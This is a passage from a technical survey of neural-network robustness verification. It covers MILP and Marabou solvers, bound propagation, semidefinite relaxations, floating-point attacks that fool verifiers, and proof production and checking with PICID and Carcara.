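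f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u·d and f ≤ b − l(1 − d).

If d is 1, the last condition becomes f ≤ b, so f equals b. If d is 0, f must be 0. Before it splits on the ReLU, the optimiser lets d take any value from 0 to 1, and eliminating d from the two upper limits leaves

f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

This is the sloping side of the triangle relaxation. Replacing both u and −l with 1,000 would change the limit to (b + 1,000)/2, which would allow an output of about 500 from a unit whose true output can't exceed 0.2.

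Tight limits also remove variables. If l is positive or u is negative, the ReLU can't switch and needs no d. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and spend more computation only on the ReLUs that might still switch. Raghunathan and colleagues, whose second semidefinite paper appeared at about the same time, called the resulting gain in scale impressive. On the convolutional MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had trained using their LP bound, the solver found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images at ε = 0.1 and proved the rest robust. The LP bound had given a certified error of 5.8%.

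The solver did much worse on the network trained on the first SDP bound. Its certified error was about 30%, compared with 20% from the second SDP bound. The relaxation could give a lower figure than the exact solver only because certified error also counts time-outs, and the solver ran out of time on 16.45% of the images. Judging by Dathathri and colleagues' later results, most of those images were probably robust.

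For a typical image, the solver had about 375 ReLUs to split on, compared with about 100 in the LP-trained network of the same size. The semidefinite program has the same number of rows for both networks.

### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou began in 2019 as a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes that first version as Reluplex's decision procedure with its own linear-programming engine, support for ReLU and max units, and limited reasoning about the network as a whole. The paper also lists the changes made since then, and little of the 2017 procedure now runs by default.

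Reluplex tightens bounds one equation at a time, while Marabou 2.0 reconstructs the layers from the equations and can carry linear bounds through them. For the two-pixel network at mid-grey, this lowers the upper bound on the sum of the two hidden units from 4ε to 3ε. Marabou offers seven analyses of this kind. By default it uses CROWN's bound propagation and repeats it whenever the search reaches a new state, so each split can fix more ReLUs as active or inactive.

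The search within each branch is also new. Reluplex repairs one ReLU pair at a time, and in the UNSAT query about the absolute-value network, a shortfall of 0.1 kept moving from one pair to another. Marabou's current procedure, DeepSoI, adds up the violations of all the pairs and searches for values that bring the total to zero. The violation is f − b for a ReLU assumed to be active and f for one assumed to be inactive. Under each set of assumptions the total is linear, so a linear program can minimise it.

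In that query, x lies between −0.4 and 0.4 and the output f₁ + f₂ must be at least 0.5. If the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, the total violation is f₁ − x + f₂, which is at least 0.1. The minimum is also 0.1 if the states are swapped, and 0.5 if both ReLUs have the same state. No choice brings the total to zero, so fixing one ReLU by shifting its violation to the other doesn't count as progress. On larger networks, DeepSoI randomly changes which ReLUs it assumes are active, tracks which ones affect the total most, and splits on those first. Wu and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure.

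Marabou 2.0 also prepares the equations so that a split only changes the bounds on existing variables. The simplex engine no longer has to rebuild its tableau after a split, which cut its running time by more than half.

Marabou can divide a query into independent parts, run them in parallel, and subdivide any that take too long. It divides the input ranges if the network has ten inputs or fewer, and splits on ReLUs otherwise. Dividing input ranges suits the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, but would be impractical for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels.

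Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications, using one processor core and a one-hour limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. They did not run the original Reluplex, so the total gain since 2017 is unknown.

Marabou now accepts more than ten types of non-linear operation, which has probably widened its use as much as its speed has. One group used it on Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, to check whether users could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Users couldn't do this for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, but Marabou found exceptions. Another group linked several copies of a robot's control network, one for each time step, and searched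 for states to which the robot would keep returning. Marabou found such loops where gradient-based searches had found none.

### Splitting with a cheap bound

Most of the strongest current verifiers use branch and bound. On the two-pixel network at mid-grey with ε = 0.10, the triangle relaxation gives a margin of +0.05 and so settles nothing. Splitting on the first ReLU, and then on the second where necessary, produces these bounds:

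```
no split                        +0.05
|-- first ReLU inactive         -0.05   closed
`-- first ReLU active           +0.05
    |-- second ReLU inactive    -0.05   closed
    `-- second ReLU active      -0.05   closed
```

Closing three branches proves that the network is robust for this image. The SDP bound was −0.01 and needed no split. Designing a verifier therefore means choosing between a few bounds that each take a lot of computation and many that each take little.

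α,β-CROWN takes the cheap side. Solving a linear program in every branch would be slow, so it uses bound propagation, which replaces each ReLU by a straight line above or below it and substitutes the lines back through the layers until only the input remains. The largest value of a linear function over the ball is then easy to compute. A graphics processor can do this for many branches at once.

The α in the name stands for the slopes of the lower lines. Suppose the margin contained z₁ − z₂ instead of z₁ + z₂. The verifier would then need an upper line for z₁ and a lower line for z₂. Any line α(x₁ − x₂) with α between 0 and 1 stays below the second ReLU, where x₁ and x₂ are the changes to the pixels. The bound on z₁ − z₂ is 3ε when α = 1 and drops to 2ε, the true maximum, when α = 0. The program adjusts thousands of such slopes by gradient steps, and it can stop at any time because every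 slope in this range gives a valid bound.

The β stands for the splits. In the branch where the first ReLU is inactive, x₁ + x₂ can't be positive, so subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) from the margin, with β ≥ 0, never lowers it, and the result is still a valid upper bound. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) that each split adds one such variable, which the program optimises along with the others. This is the dual argument that Raghunathan and colleagues used in training, applied to Reluplex's case splits.

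NeuralSAT keeps more of the SMT solver. It treats the state of each ReLU as a Boolean variable and uses relaxations to test whether a set of assumed states allows a violation. If a relaxation rules out a violation, NeuralSAT can learn a clause that excludes that combination of states. For example, suppose no violation is possible when ReLU 5 is active and ReLU 12 is inactive, whatever the states of the other units. NeuralSAT stores the clause "ReLU 5 is inactive or ReLU 12 is active". If it later assumes that ReLU 5 is active in a distant part of the search, the clause fixes ReLU 12 as active without another relaxation.

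Reluplex used the cause of a conflict only to decide how many splits to undo, and Marabou's developers were still adding clause learning in 2024. A learned clause helps more when it mentions fewer states. A clause that lists every split made so far rules out only the branch the solver has just closed, so it saves no work unless the solver restarts its search in a different order.

### Why better lines are not enough

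Bound propagation can't become arbitrarily tight without splits. In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues examined what they called a convex relaxation barrier. *SDP-CROWN* summarises their result as showing that, for l-infinity balls, the lines used in bound propagation are already essentially the best possible for a method that treats each neuron separately.

The two-pixel network shows why. At mid-grey, the limits on both weighted sums are exact and neither triangle can be tighter, so changing the lines or using a faster optimiser cannot reduce the 3ε. To reduce it, a verifier has to split the problem into cases or consider the two units together.

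*SDP-CROWN* compares linear and semidefinite programs on a small MNIST network. The perturbations were *l2 balls*, which limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A linear program with the tightest limits that further linear programs could provide verified only 9% of 200 images. A full semidefinite program verified 53%, close to the upper bound of 54% established with PGD, but took 0.3 hours per image.

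### The cost of considering all pairs

A semidefinite program has a variable for every pair of units, and the time to solve it grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. In 2018, solving one with a 1,285-row matrix took about 25 minutes. With cubic growth, a network with 65,000 units would take about six years per image, and the matrix alone would need 34 gigabytes of storage.

Dathathri and colleagues avoided storing the matrix. They returned to the dual form from *Certified defenses against adversarial examples*, where each step needs only one eigenvector. An eigenvector algorithm needs only the product of the matrix and a vector, which they computed by running values forwards and backwards through the network. Memory use then grows with the number of units instead of its square.

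With this solver they moved to larger networks not trained for verification. Under l-infinity perturbations, they raised the verified share of images from 1% to 88% on an MNIST network and from 6% to 40% on a CIFAR-10 network. This was strong evidence for the semidefinite approach, but it did not lead for long. In 2021, Shiqi Wang and colleagues reported that their method, β-CROWN, verified more images than semidefinite methods in about a thousandth of the time, even when they stopped its search early. For l-infinity balls, computing many quick bounds had worked better than computing a single slow one.

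*SDP-CROWN* still describes full semidefinite programs as prohibitive above 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware.

### When the semidefinite bound is exact

The computation needed for the semidefinite bound would be easier to justify if the bound were usually exact, since an exact bound makes splitting unnecessary. Zhang worked out when the bound is exact for his modified attack problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that brings a layer's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target.

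For a single ReLU with a target of 1, the relaxation is inexact only if the original input x is zero or negative and ρ is at least 1/(1 + |x|) but less than 1. For example, if x = −1 and ρ = 0.75, the output has to come within 0.75 of the target, so the input must rise from −1 to 0.25, a change of 1.25. The relaxation also allows vectors that tilt away from the direction of ordinary numbers, and one of these has to move only about 1.15. With ρ = 0.4, tilting doesn't shorten the distance, and the relaxation gives the true answer of 1.6.

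Zhang proved that the relaxation is exact for a whole hidden layer when ρ is small enough and the original weighted sums are close enough to the target. How close depends on the weights. These conditions help explain why his experiments with one layer came out so well, but they don't describe the usual verification problem, where the attacker only has to make a wrong class win. That problem corresponds to an infinitely large ρ, with the target moving away at the same rate, and Zhang expected the relaxation to be generally loose for it.

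### Deep networks can defeat the solver

Depth also causes a numerical problem. Most semidefinite solvers are *interior-point* methods, which approach the optimum from inside the set of permitted matrices. The set has an inside only if it contains a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that the sets for deep networks often contain no such matrix.

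A single unit that is always inactive gives the matrix a zero eigenvalue, because the unit's output is zero and the corresponding diagonal entry must therefore be zero. Quick bounds identify many of these units, and the program can delete them, but finding every one is as hard as verifying the network. Ueda and colleagues also proved that a unit with very small weights forces an eigenvalue close to zero.

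In tests on MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, the solver for the 2018 relaxation succeeded on 98% of the problems with eight layers, 14% with ten and none with twelve. These networks have at most 240 hidden units, so the cubic growth in computation can't be the reason for the failures.

The most effective remedy was to drop the lower and upper limits on the hidden units. With this change, the solver succeeded on every problem with twelve layers and on 66% of those with sixteen, and the bounds were only slightly looser. Ueda and colleagues conclude that researchers had copied these limits from linear programming without a good reason.

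This result is hard to reconcile with the 2018 experiments, in which Raghunathan and colleagues left out the same limits and more than 90% of images lacked a certificate. However, Ueda and colleagues measured the average change in the bound rather than the number of certificates, and they used very narrow networks and only problems that every method could solve. A small average change can still push many margins past zero. Their remedy makes deeper problems solvable, but engineers should check that the answers remain useful before adopting it.

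Dual bounds remain valid even if the feasible set has no interior, but the solver may fail to find a good bound or to detect that it has found one.

### One extra number per layer

*SDP-CROWN* applies semidefinite reasoning to one layer at a time and passes the result to bound propagation. Its four authors include Richard Zhang, who wrote the analysis of exactness, and Huan Zhang, lead author on the original CROWN paper.

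The method is designed for l2 balls. An attacker can change every pixel by the full ε in an l-infinity ball, but in an l2 ball of radius ρ, changing one pixel by ρ leaves no room to change any other. Ordinary bound propagation loses this restriction because it encloses the ball in a box before computing its linear bounds, and in n dimensions the corners of that box are √n·ρ from the centre.

Take two ReLUs whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in an l2 ball of radius 1 around zero. Bound propagation uses

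max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

The constant 1 is necessary at the corner of the box where both inputs are 1, but that corner is outside the ball. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and replaces the constant by

½(λ + 1/(2λ)),

which is valid for any positive λ. With λ = 1 the constant is 0.75, and the best choice, λ = 0.71, lowers it to 0.71. The first term on the right, (x₁ + x₂)/2, can reach 0.71 in the ball, so the bound on the two outputs together falls from 1.71 to 1.41, which is the true maximum.

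For n ReLUs, the constant falls from n/2 to √n/2, so for 100 ReLUs it falls from 50 to 5. The proof covers a single layer of ReLUs with the ball centred at zero, where the constant is the smallest possible for the given slopes. For other centres and whole networks, the evidence comes from experiments.

λ is the only new variable for the entire layer, whereas a full semidefinite program would have about n² variables. It comes from the dual of a small semidefinite program, as the multiplier of the condition that the inputs stay in the ball. The program optimises λ together with the slopes α.

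The largest test used a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers, three ordinary layers, about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The l2 radius was 8/255. *Verified accuracy* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the method proves robust.

| Method | Verified accuracy on 200 images | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN (bound propagation) | 2.5% | 47 s |
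| β-CROWN (with splits) | 5.0% | 289 s |
| BICCOS (with splits and additional constraints) | 6.0% | 282 s |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 47.5% | 1.2 s for the whole network |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |
| Upper limit from PGD | 72.5% | – |

The Lipschitz method, which works like the spectral bound of 2018, does so well here because the researchers retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants. Bound propagation gains much less from this training, so the comparison somewhat disadvantages it. SDP-CROWN's bounds are also somewhat looser than those of a full semidefinite program. On the small MNIST network where the full program verified 53% of images, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% and β-CROWN 36%.

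These l2 results give little information about the l-infinity balls used in most of the work on both sides. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an l-infinity ball fits inside an l2 ball only if its radius is about 55 times smaller. A certificate for an l2 radius of 8/255 therefore covers l-infinity changes of up to 0.14/255, or about a seventh of one brightness level. Comparing the 65,000 neurons with the 1,285 rows of 2018 doesn't measure progress on the same problem.

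### Networks without special training

SDP-CROWN's bounds become loose on networks with large Lipschitz constants. It describes the possible inputs to each layer by an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the units, but a weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid. For example, if two units have nearly the same weights, their sums rise and fall together, and the true region is a thin slanted strip. An untilted ellipsoid that encloses the strip has to be much fatter.

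Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape. Handling it exactly would require a large semidefinite condition at every layer, so they use a stricter condition based on comparing each diagonal entry of a matrix with the other entries in its row. The stricter condition is easy to compute, especially for convolutional layers, where most entries are zero. They also let the program choose the slopes of the lines freely, and they run the method inside α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound search.

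They tested it under l2 perturbations on five convolutional networks trained without any limit on the Lipschitz constant:

| Network and l2 radius | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with splits | Upper limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training, 0.15 | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% (7 s) | 98.5% |
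| CIFAR-10, normal training, 8/255 | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, another adversarially trained network, 32/255 | 12.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

The percentages are verified accuracies. On every network, the new bound verified more images without splits than β-CROWN did with splits, and adding splits to the new bound verified still more. On the 65,000-neuron network, the version with splits reached 70.5%, two percentage points below the upper limit given by PGD, in an average of 14 seconds.

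The evidence for reasoning about neurons jointly is stronger here than in 2018. Ordinary bound propagation still did far worse, even though these five networks were not trained to suit the bound and the search could make as many splits as time allowed.

### The l-infinity problem in 2026

Progress on full semidefinite programs for l-infinity balls has been slower. The 2018 relaxation needs a separate program for each wrong class, so an image from a dataset with 100 classes needs up to 99. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) combine these into one program. They add a 0/1 variable for each wrong class and require exactly one to be 1, so that solving the program selects the class that comes closest to winning. They then relax these variables with the rest of the problem. To keep the matrix small, they replace every ReLU that is always active with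 the weighted sum it takes as input.

The table compares their solver with the layer-by-layer program of Batten and colleagues and with the 2018 relaxation. It shows how many correctly classified images each method certified and the average time per image on a 64-core machine.

| Network | ε | Boyer and colleagues | Batten and colleagues | 2018 relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine layers of 100 units | 0.026 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 559 s | 6,717 s |
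| MNIST, nine layers of 200 units | 0.015 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 906 s | 48,817 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | 72,136 s for one image | solver failed |

(The MNIST times for the 2018 relaxation are averages over 30 images.)

Combining the classes helps a lot when there are 100 of them. With ten classes, the results are mixed, and on the smallest network the new solver was slower than the layer-by-layer one and certified fewer images. Boyer and colleagues attribute some of the drop in certified images to removing the active ReLUs, which loosens some of the remaining conditions. Even their own fastest run took more than half an hour per image, and the perturbations were much smaller than the 0.1 that Raghunathan and colleagues used on shallower networks.

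A tighter relaxation might justify such times. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) study one that forbids negative products between neurons. This relaxation is often exact on small random networks, but a standard solver ran out of memory on a network with only eleven hidden layers of eleven units. They therefore represent the matrix by two numbers per row. The solving time then grows much more slowly, and on a network with ten hidden units the answer matched an exact solver's in 95% of the queries.

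However, the shortcut makes the problem non-convex, so the solver can stop at a solution that isn't the best one and whose value is not a valid bound. Dathathri and colleagues' dual solver gives a valid bound wherever it stops. Zhang and colleagues devised a check that confirms when a solution is the best, but in their experiments the check required solving a full-size semidefinite program. They leave a faster check to future work.

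Bound propagation with splits is still the practical choice for large networks under l-infinity perturbations, and it works well when training has left few ReLUs able to switch. Otherwise it can fail badly, as it did on the PGD-trained networks that Mao and colleagues tested. A joint bound could help most on networks like these. Chiu and colleagues derive a version of their method for l-infinity balls, but they report experiments only for l2.

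## How far a reported proof can be trusted

A soundness proof covers an algorithm as written on paper, usually with exact real numbers. The program that implements it rounds most of its results and may contain bugs. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers in Reluplex because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower, and a large query can take millions of pivots.

To limit accumulated rounding errors, Reluplex checks how closely the variables' current values satisfy the original equations and rebuilds the tableau if the error is too large. A rebuild takes far fewer pivots than the search has already made, so it introduces less error. But this check only covers the current values. If rounding makes a bound slightly too tight and the solver closes a branch because of it, the check won't detect the mistake. To guarantee the results, Katz and colleagues suggested replaying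 them in exact arithmetic or having the solver produce proofs for a separate program to check.

### A number that disappears

Double-precision numbers hold about 16 significant digits. Adding 1 to 10¹⁷ therefore gives 10¹⁷, and then subtracting 10¹⁷ leaves 0. If the computer subtracts 10¹⁷ before adding 1, the answer is 1.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network that exploits this. One of its units adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and a constant of 1, in that order, so it outputs 1. They attacked MIPVerify, the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues, which passes its equations to a general-purpose optimiser that may add the numbers in a different order. With each of three optimisers, MIPVerify treated the unit as always zero and missed whatever the unit switched on.

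Zombori and colleagues then used the unit as the switch for a backdoor in Wong and Kolter's convolutional MNIST network. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, and at ε = 0.1 an attacker can brighten it enough to trigger the backdoor. The true error under attack is therefore 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

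A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to notice, but an attacker can replace a huge weight with a chain of smaller ones. For example, 20 weights averaging about 6.5 can replace a weight of 2⁵⁴, and networks disguised this way still fooled the verifier in more than 90% of trials. A better defence than looking for huge weights is to change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size. This doesn't affect the network's normal behaviour, but it stops the two huge weights from cancelling. The change permanently disables the backdoor about half the time, and in a test where the backdoor survived, the verifier detected it on 98.3% of the images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks would get past this defence.

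### Ordinary networks and extraordinary images

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples to MIPVerify's robustness proofs without changing the network's weights. They took an image for which the verifier had proved the network robust and dimmed it until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the verifier to find the image closest to being misclassified within the range of perturbations the proof covered, and randomly changed its pixels by less than a millionth until the actual network misclassified it.

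The attack was tried on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, each with five implementations of the same convolution, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded in half of the 64 attempts on the Winograd implementation, which is faster than the others but rounds less accurately. All five implementations use the same weights, but an image that fools one may not fool another, so a proof about "the network" leaves unclear which implementation it applies to.

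Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify would accept, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of its proofs are wrong. The looser bound of CROWN, the bound-propagation method, gave some protection here, as it certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the dimmed ones.

That protection fails if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one unit's weighted sum can reach zero but never exceed it in exact arithmetic, and gave the competing class a constant score of 10⁻⁷. CROWN classified the unit as always inactive. When the network ran, rounding pushed the unit's output above 10⁻⁷, which changed the label.

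Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger ball than necessary, to leave room for rounding errors, guarantees nothing unless someone knows how large those errors can be. They see more promise in verifiers that round every bound in the safe direction, or in networks whose weights and activations take only a limited set of values, so that the program can round the errors away.

### The network that actually runs

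A verifier usually reads the network from a file in the ONNX exchange format. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence and refers to the manuals of outside software for some details of other operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) adds that such formats also hide the number types and optimisations of the final program. One could verify the program's code directly, but tools for that don't scale to large networks.

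Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much the difference between the file and the running program matters for a simple kind of certificate. The certificate multiplies the radius of an l2 ball by a limit on how fast the margin can change, much like the spectral bound of 2018. Murray tested a formally proven certifier that does this in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors came only from running the networks it certified.

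On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, a search around every certified test image found none. Murray then added a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. These changes would cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic, but the network uses single precision, where numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the units' values. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of these certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, the same change produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9%.

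Murray's own certifier calculates how much rounding could change the scores anywhere in the ball and requires the margin to cover that change as well. It takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the false certificates that the search found. The extra requirement rules out few genuine certificates except on CIFAR-10. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but nobody has formally verified the Python program that applies it.

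These experiments suggest that rounding in the network seldom matters at useful radii when nobody has tampered with the network. The risk is much greater when a developer submits a network for approval and would benefit from misleading the verifier.

### An eigenvalue that must not be too low

Numerical errors can also invalidate the semidefinite bounds. The dual bound that Raghunathan and colleagues used in training holds for any dual variables, so rounding errors in those variables don't make it invalid. But the bound also contains the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and if the program underestimates that eigenvalue, the certificate may be false.

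"Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples" uses the Lanczos method to find the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of a matrix M. The method approaches this eigenvalue from below. For any vector v of length 1, vᵀMv is at most the largest eigenvalue, and Lanczos computes the maximum of vᵀMv over length-1 combinations of the vectors it has built so far. It therefore reaches the true value only when it has built enough of them.

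The network with one input and one hidden unit, where an attacker can raise the margin by exactly ε, shows the danger. With all the dual variables at zero, the largest eigenvalue is √2, or about 1.41. The bound on the increase is three quarters of the eigenvalue, times ε. Suppose Lanczos starts from a vector that gives equal weight to the first two entries and none to the third. The table compares it with Gram iteration, a method that approaches from above:

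| Step | Lanczos estimate | Resulting bound | Gram estimate | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.75ε (false) | 2.00 | 1.50ε |
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.02ε | 1.68 | 1.26ε |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06ε | 1.54 | 1.16ε |

Murray uses Gram iteration to bound how far each layer's weights can stretch a vector. The method starts from the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never below the largest eigenvalue. It then repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and takes the matching root of the result. Stopping early loosens the bound but never makes it false. The program runs the iteration in double precision, tracks the rounding error, and provably never underestimates the stretch.

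Errors in the eigenvalue matter more for larger networks because the bound multiplies the eigenvalue by the number of rows. For the MNIST network with 1,285 rows, at ε = 0.1, underestimating the eigenvalue by 0.01 lowers the bound on the margin by 0.32, which could easily make a failed certificate appear to succeed.

The program can use quick estimates of the eigenvalue during training to find good dual variables, then calculate the eigenvalue carefully once at the end, for example by a full decomposition with a small allowance for rounding. However, a full decomposition needs the whole matrix in memory. Dathathri and colleagues' solver scales to large networks because it doesn't store that matrix, so this is impractical for the largest networks.

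Some later methods avoid computing the eigenvalue. Chiu and colleagues use a condition that compares each diagonal entry with the rest of its row. A simple test of this type adds the absolute values of the entries in each row. In the example the totals are 1, 2 and 1, so the largest eigenvalue is at most 2. This gives a bound of 1.5ε, which is loose but valid. *SDP-CROWN* uses an explicit formula that holds for any positive value of its extra variable. Both methods still involve rounding, but an error analysis only has to follow additions, multiplications and divisions.

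### One leaf of a proof

Unlike a SAT answer, an UNSAT answer doesn't come with a violating input as evidence. In 2022 Omri Isac, Barrett, Katz and a co-author therefore added proof production to Marabou. The proof is a tree that follows the solver's case splits. Each leaf represents a branch the solver ruled out and contains a list of multipliers called a *Farkas vector*. Multiplying the branch's equations by these numbers and adding them up gives an equation that can't hold within the variables' bounds.

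Take the earlier query about the network that computes |x|, where x lies between −0.4 and 0.4 and the output y must be at least 0.5. In the branch where the first ReLU is active, the second ReLU's output f₂ must be zero, and the proof records this step as a *lemma*. The leaf then combines three equations:

| Equation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| x − b₁ = 0 | 1 |
| b₁ − f₁ = 0 (the ReLU is active) | 1 |
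| y − f₁ − f₂ = 0 | −1 |
| **Sum: x − y + f₂ = 0** | |

Since f₂ is zero, x − y must be zero. But x is at most 0.4 and y is at least 0.5, so x − y is at most 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. This contradiction closes the branch. The inactive branch has a similar leaf, with −x in place of x.

A checker only has to multiply, add and compare, which it can do in exact arithmetic. It doesn't matter how the solver found the multipliers, or whether they are slightly wrong. If rounding had changed the last one to −1.0001, the sum would contain an extra 0.0001 × f₁. The largest possible value of the sum would still be about −0.1, so the proof at that leaf would be valid.

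The multipliers are the dual variables of a linear program. As with the semidefinite bound, the solver can search with rounded numbers as long as the final check is reliable.

### Making the proofs smaller

The tree can be very large. In one set of experiments on the aircraft networks, the proofs contained an average of 302,021 Farkas vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas. Many of the lemmas were unnecessary because Marabou had recorded every bound it derived, whether or not a leaf later used it.

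*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes these by working backwards from each leaf. It also removes some lemmas that a leaf uses but doesn't need. In the example, the leaf's sum is at most −0.1, so there is 0.1 to spare. The proof has to keep the lemma about f₂, because without it f₂ could be as high as 0.4 and the sum could reach 0.3. If the lemma had only lowered f₂'s upper limit from 0.05 to 0, the sum would still be at most −0.05 without it, and the lemma could be removed.

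On the aircraft networks, this reduced the average proof to 52,890 vectors and the time to check it from 66 seconds to 8, but verification took 11% longer. Across six benchmarks, the best version shortened proofs by 37% to 82%. The original program ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 aircraft queries. Removing only the unused lemmas eliminated these failures and raised the number of UNSAT answers from 82 to 107.

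### PICID and an independent checker

Even a small proof is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it. Marabou's proofs had their own format and checker, and the checker might also contain bugs. According to *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), only one checker for neural network proofs has been formally verified, and it is limited to small networks.

PICID combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for Boolean logic. It writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so an existing program, Carcara, can check them. Carcara isn't formally verified either, but it uses exact arithmetic, has far less code than PICID, and comes from different developers.

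PICID also uses the proofs to speed up its search. When it closes a branch, it finds the case splits that produced the bounds used by the Farkas vector, and learns a clause from those splits alone. On queries that both programs solved, PICID reached UNSAT answers 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs. With 16 processor cores, it was 4 to 10 times as fast.

The 2026 version of the paper reports these results for the 16-core runs:

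| Benchmark | Units per network | UNSAT answers | Valid proof | Proof with gaps | Invalid proof | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks | 300 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Control systems | 64–198 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 128 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST | 512–1,024 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

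Carcara finished checking 532 proofs and found 527 of them valid, just over 99%. But PICID gave 598 UNSAT answers, so only 88% of its UNSAT answers had a proof that Carcara found valid. 54 answers had no proof because they came from *preprocessing*, in which Marabou simplifies the query before the search begins, and PICID's proofs do not cover that stage.

The failures are the best argument for producing proofs. On one control-system query, PICID answered UNSAT although Marabou had found a violation, but PICID's proof had gaps. PICID tests each leaf's Farkas vector before writing the leaf and marks the leaf as unproven if the test fails, so the gaps showed which branches the solver might have closed by mistake. For two other UNSAT answers, PICID wrote proofs without flagging a problem, and Carcara rejected them. A proof checker can therefore flag a problem on its own, whereas the annual competition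 penalises a wrong UNSAT answer only if another tool finds a violation.

Producing proofs makes PICID slower than the best tools in the 2026 competition. With 16 cores and 90 minutes per query, it solved 155 of the 180 aircraft queries, while those tools solved them all in under two minutes each. PICID is slower partly because it doesn't use those tools' bound propagation, which is harder to turn into detailed proofs.

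NeuralSAT solved all 180 aircraft queries and writes shorter proofs, but these leave much more for its checker to compute. In the same experiments, only 58 of its 135 UNSAT answers had a proof that passed the check. Isac and colleagues add that the checker relies on an optimiser that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect the check as well.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, want to make proofs practical for larger networks by merging similar units to form a smaller network. One part of the proof would show that the smaller network satisfies the property, and another that it allows every output the original can produce. They describe this as work in progress and have not yet measured how much it helps.

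Even a complete Alethe proof covers only equations over real numbers. It doesn't prove that these equations match the ONNX file, or that the program on the aircraft computes what they describe. So it would not have prevented attacks like Murray's, in which the certifier's own arithmetic was exact.

### Two kinds of certificate

A certificate in the semidefinite papers is just a number, the bound, whereas PICID's evidence is a file that another program can check. An engineer who receives only the bound must trust the program that calculated it or repeat the calculation. If the dual variables come with the bound, someone else can check it without solving the semidefinite program again.

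In the example with one input and one hidden unit, a reader can check the claim that the matrix's largest eigenvalue is at most 1.5 by subtracting the matrix from 1.5 times the identity matrix and applying Gaussian elimination. The numbers left on the diagonal are 3/2, 5/6 and 3/10, which are all positive, so the claim is true. For a claimed bound of 1.4, the last number is −7/120, and the check correctly fails because the largest eigenvalue is about 1.41.

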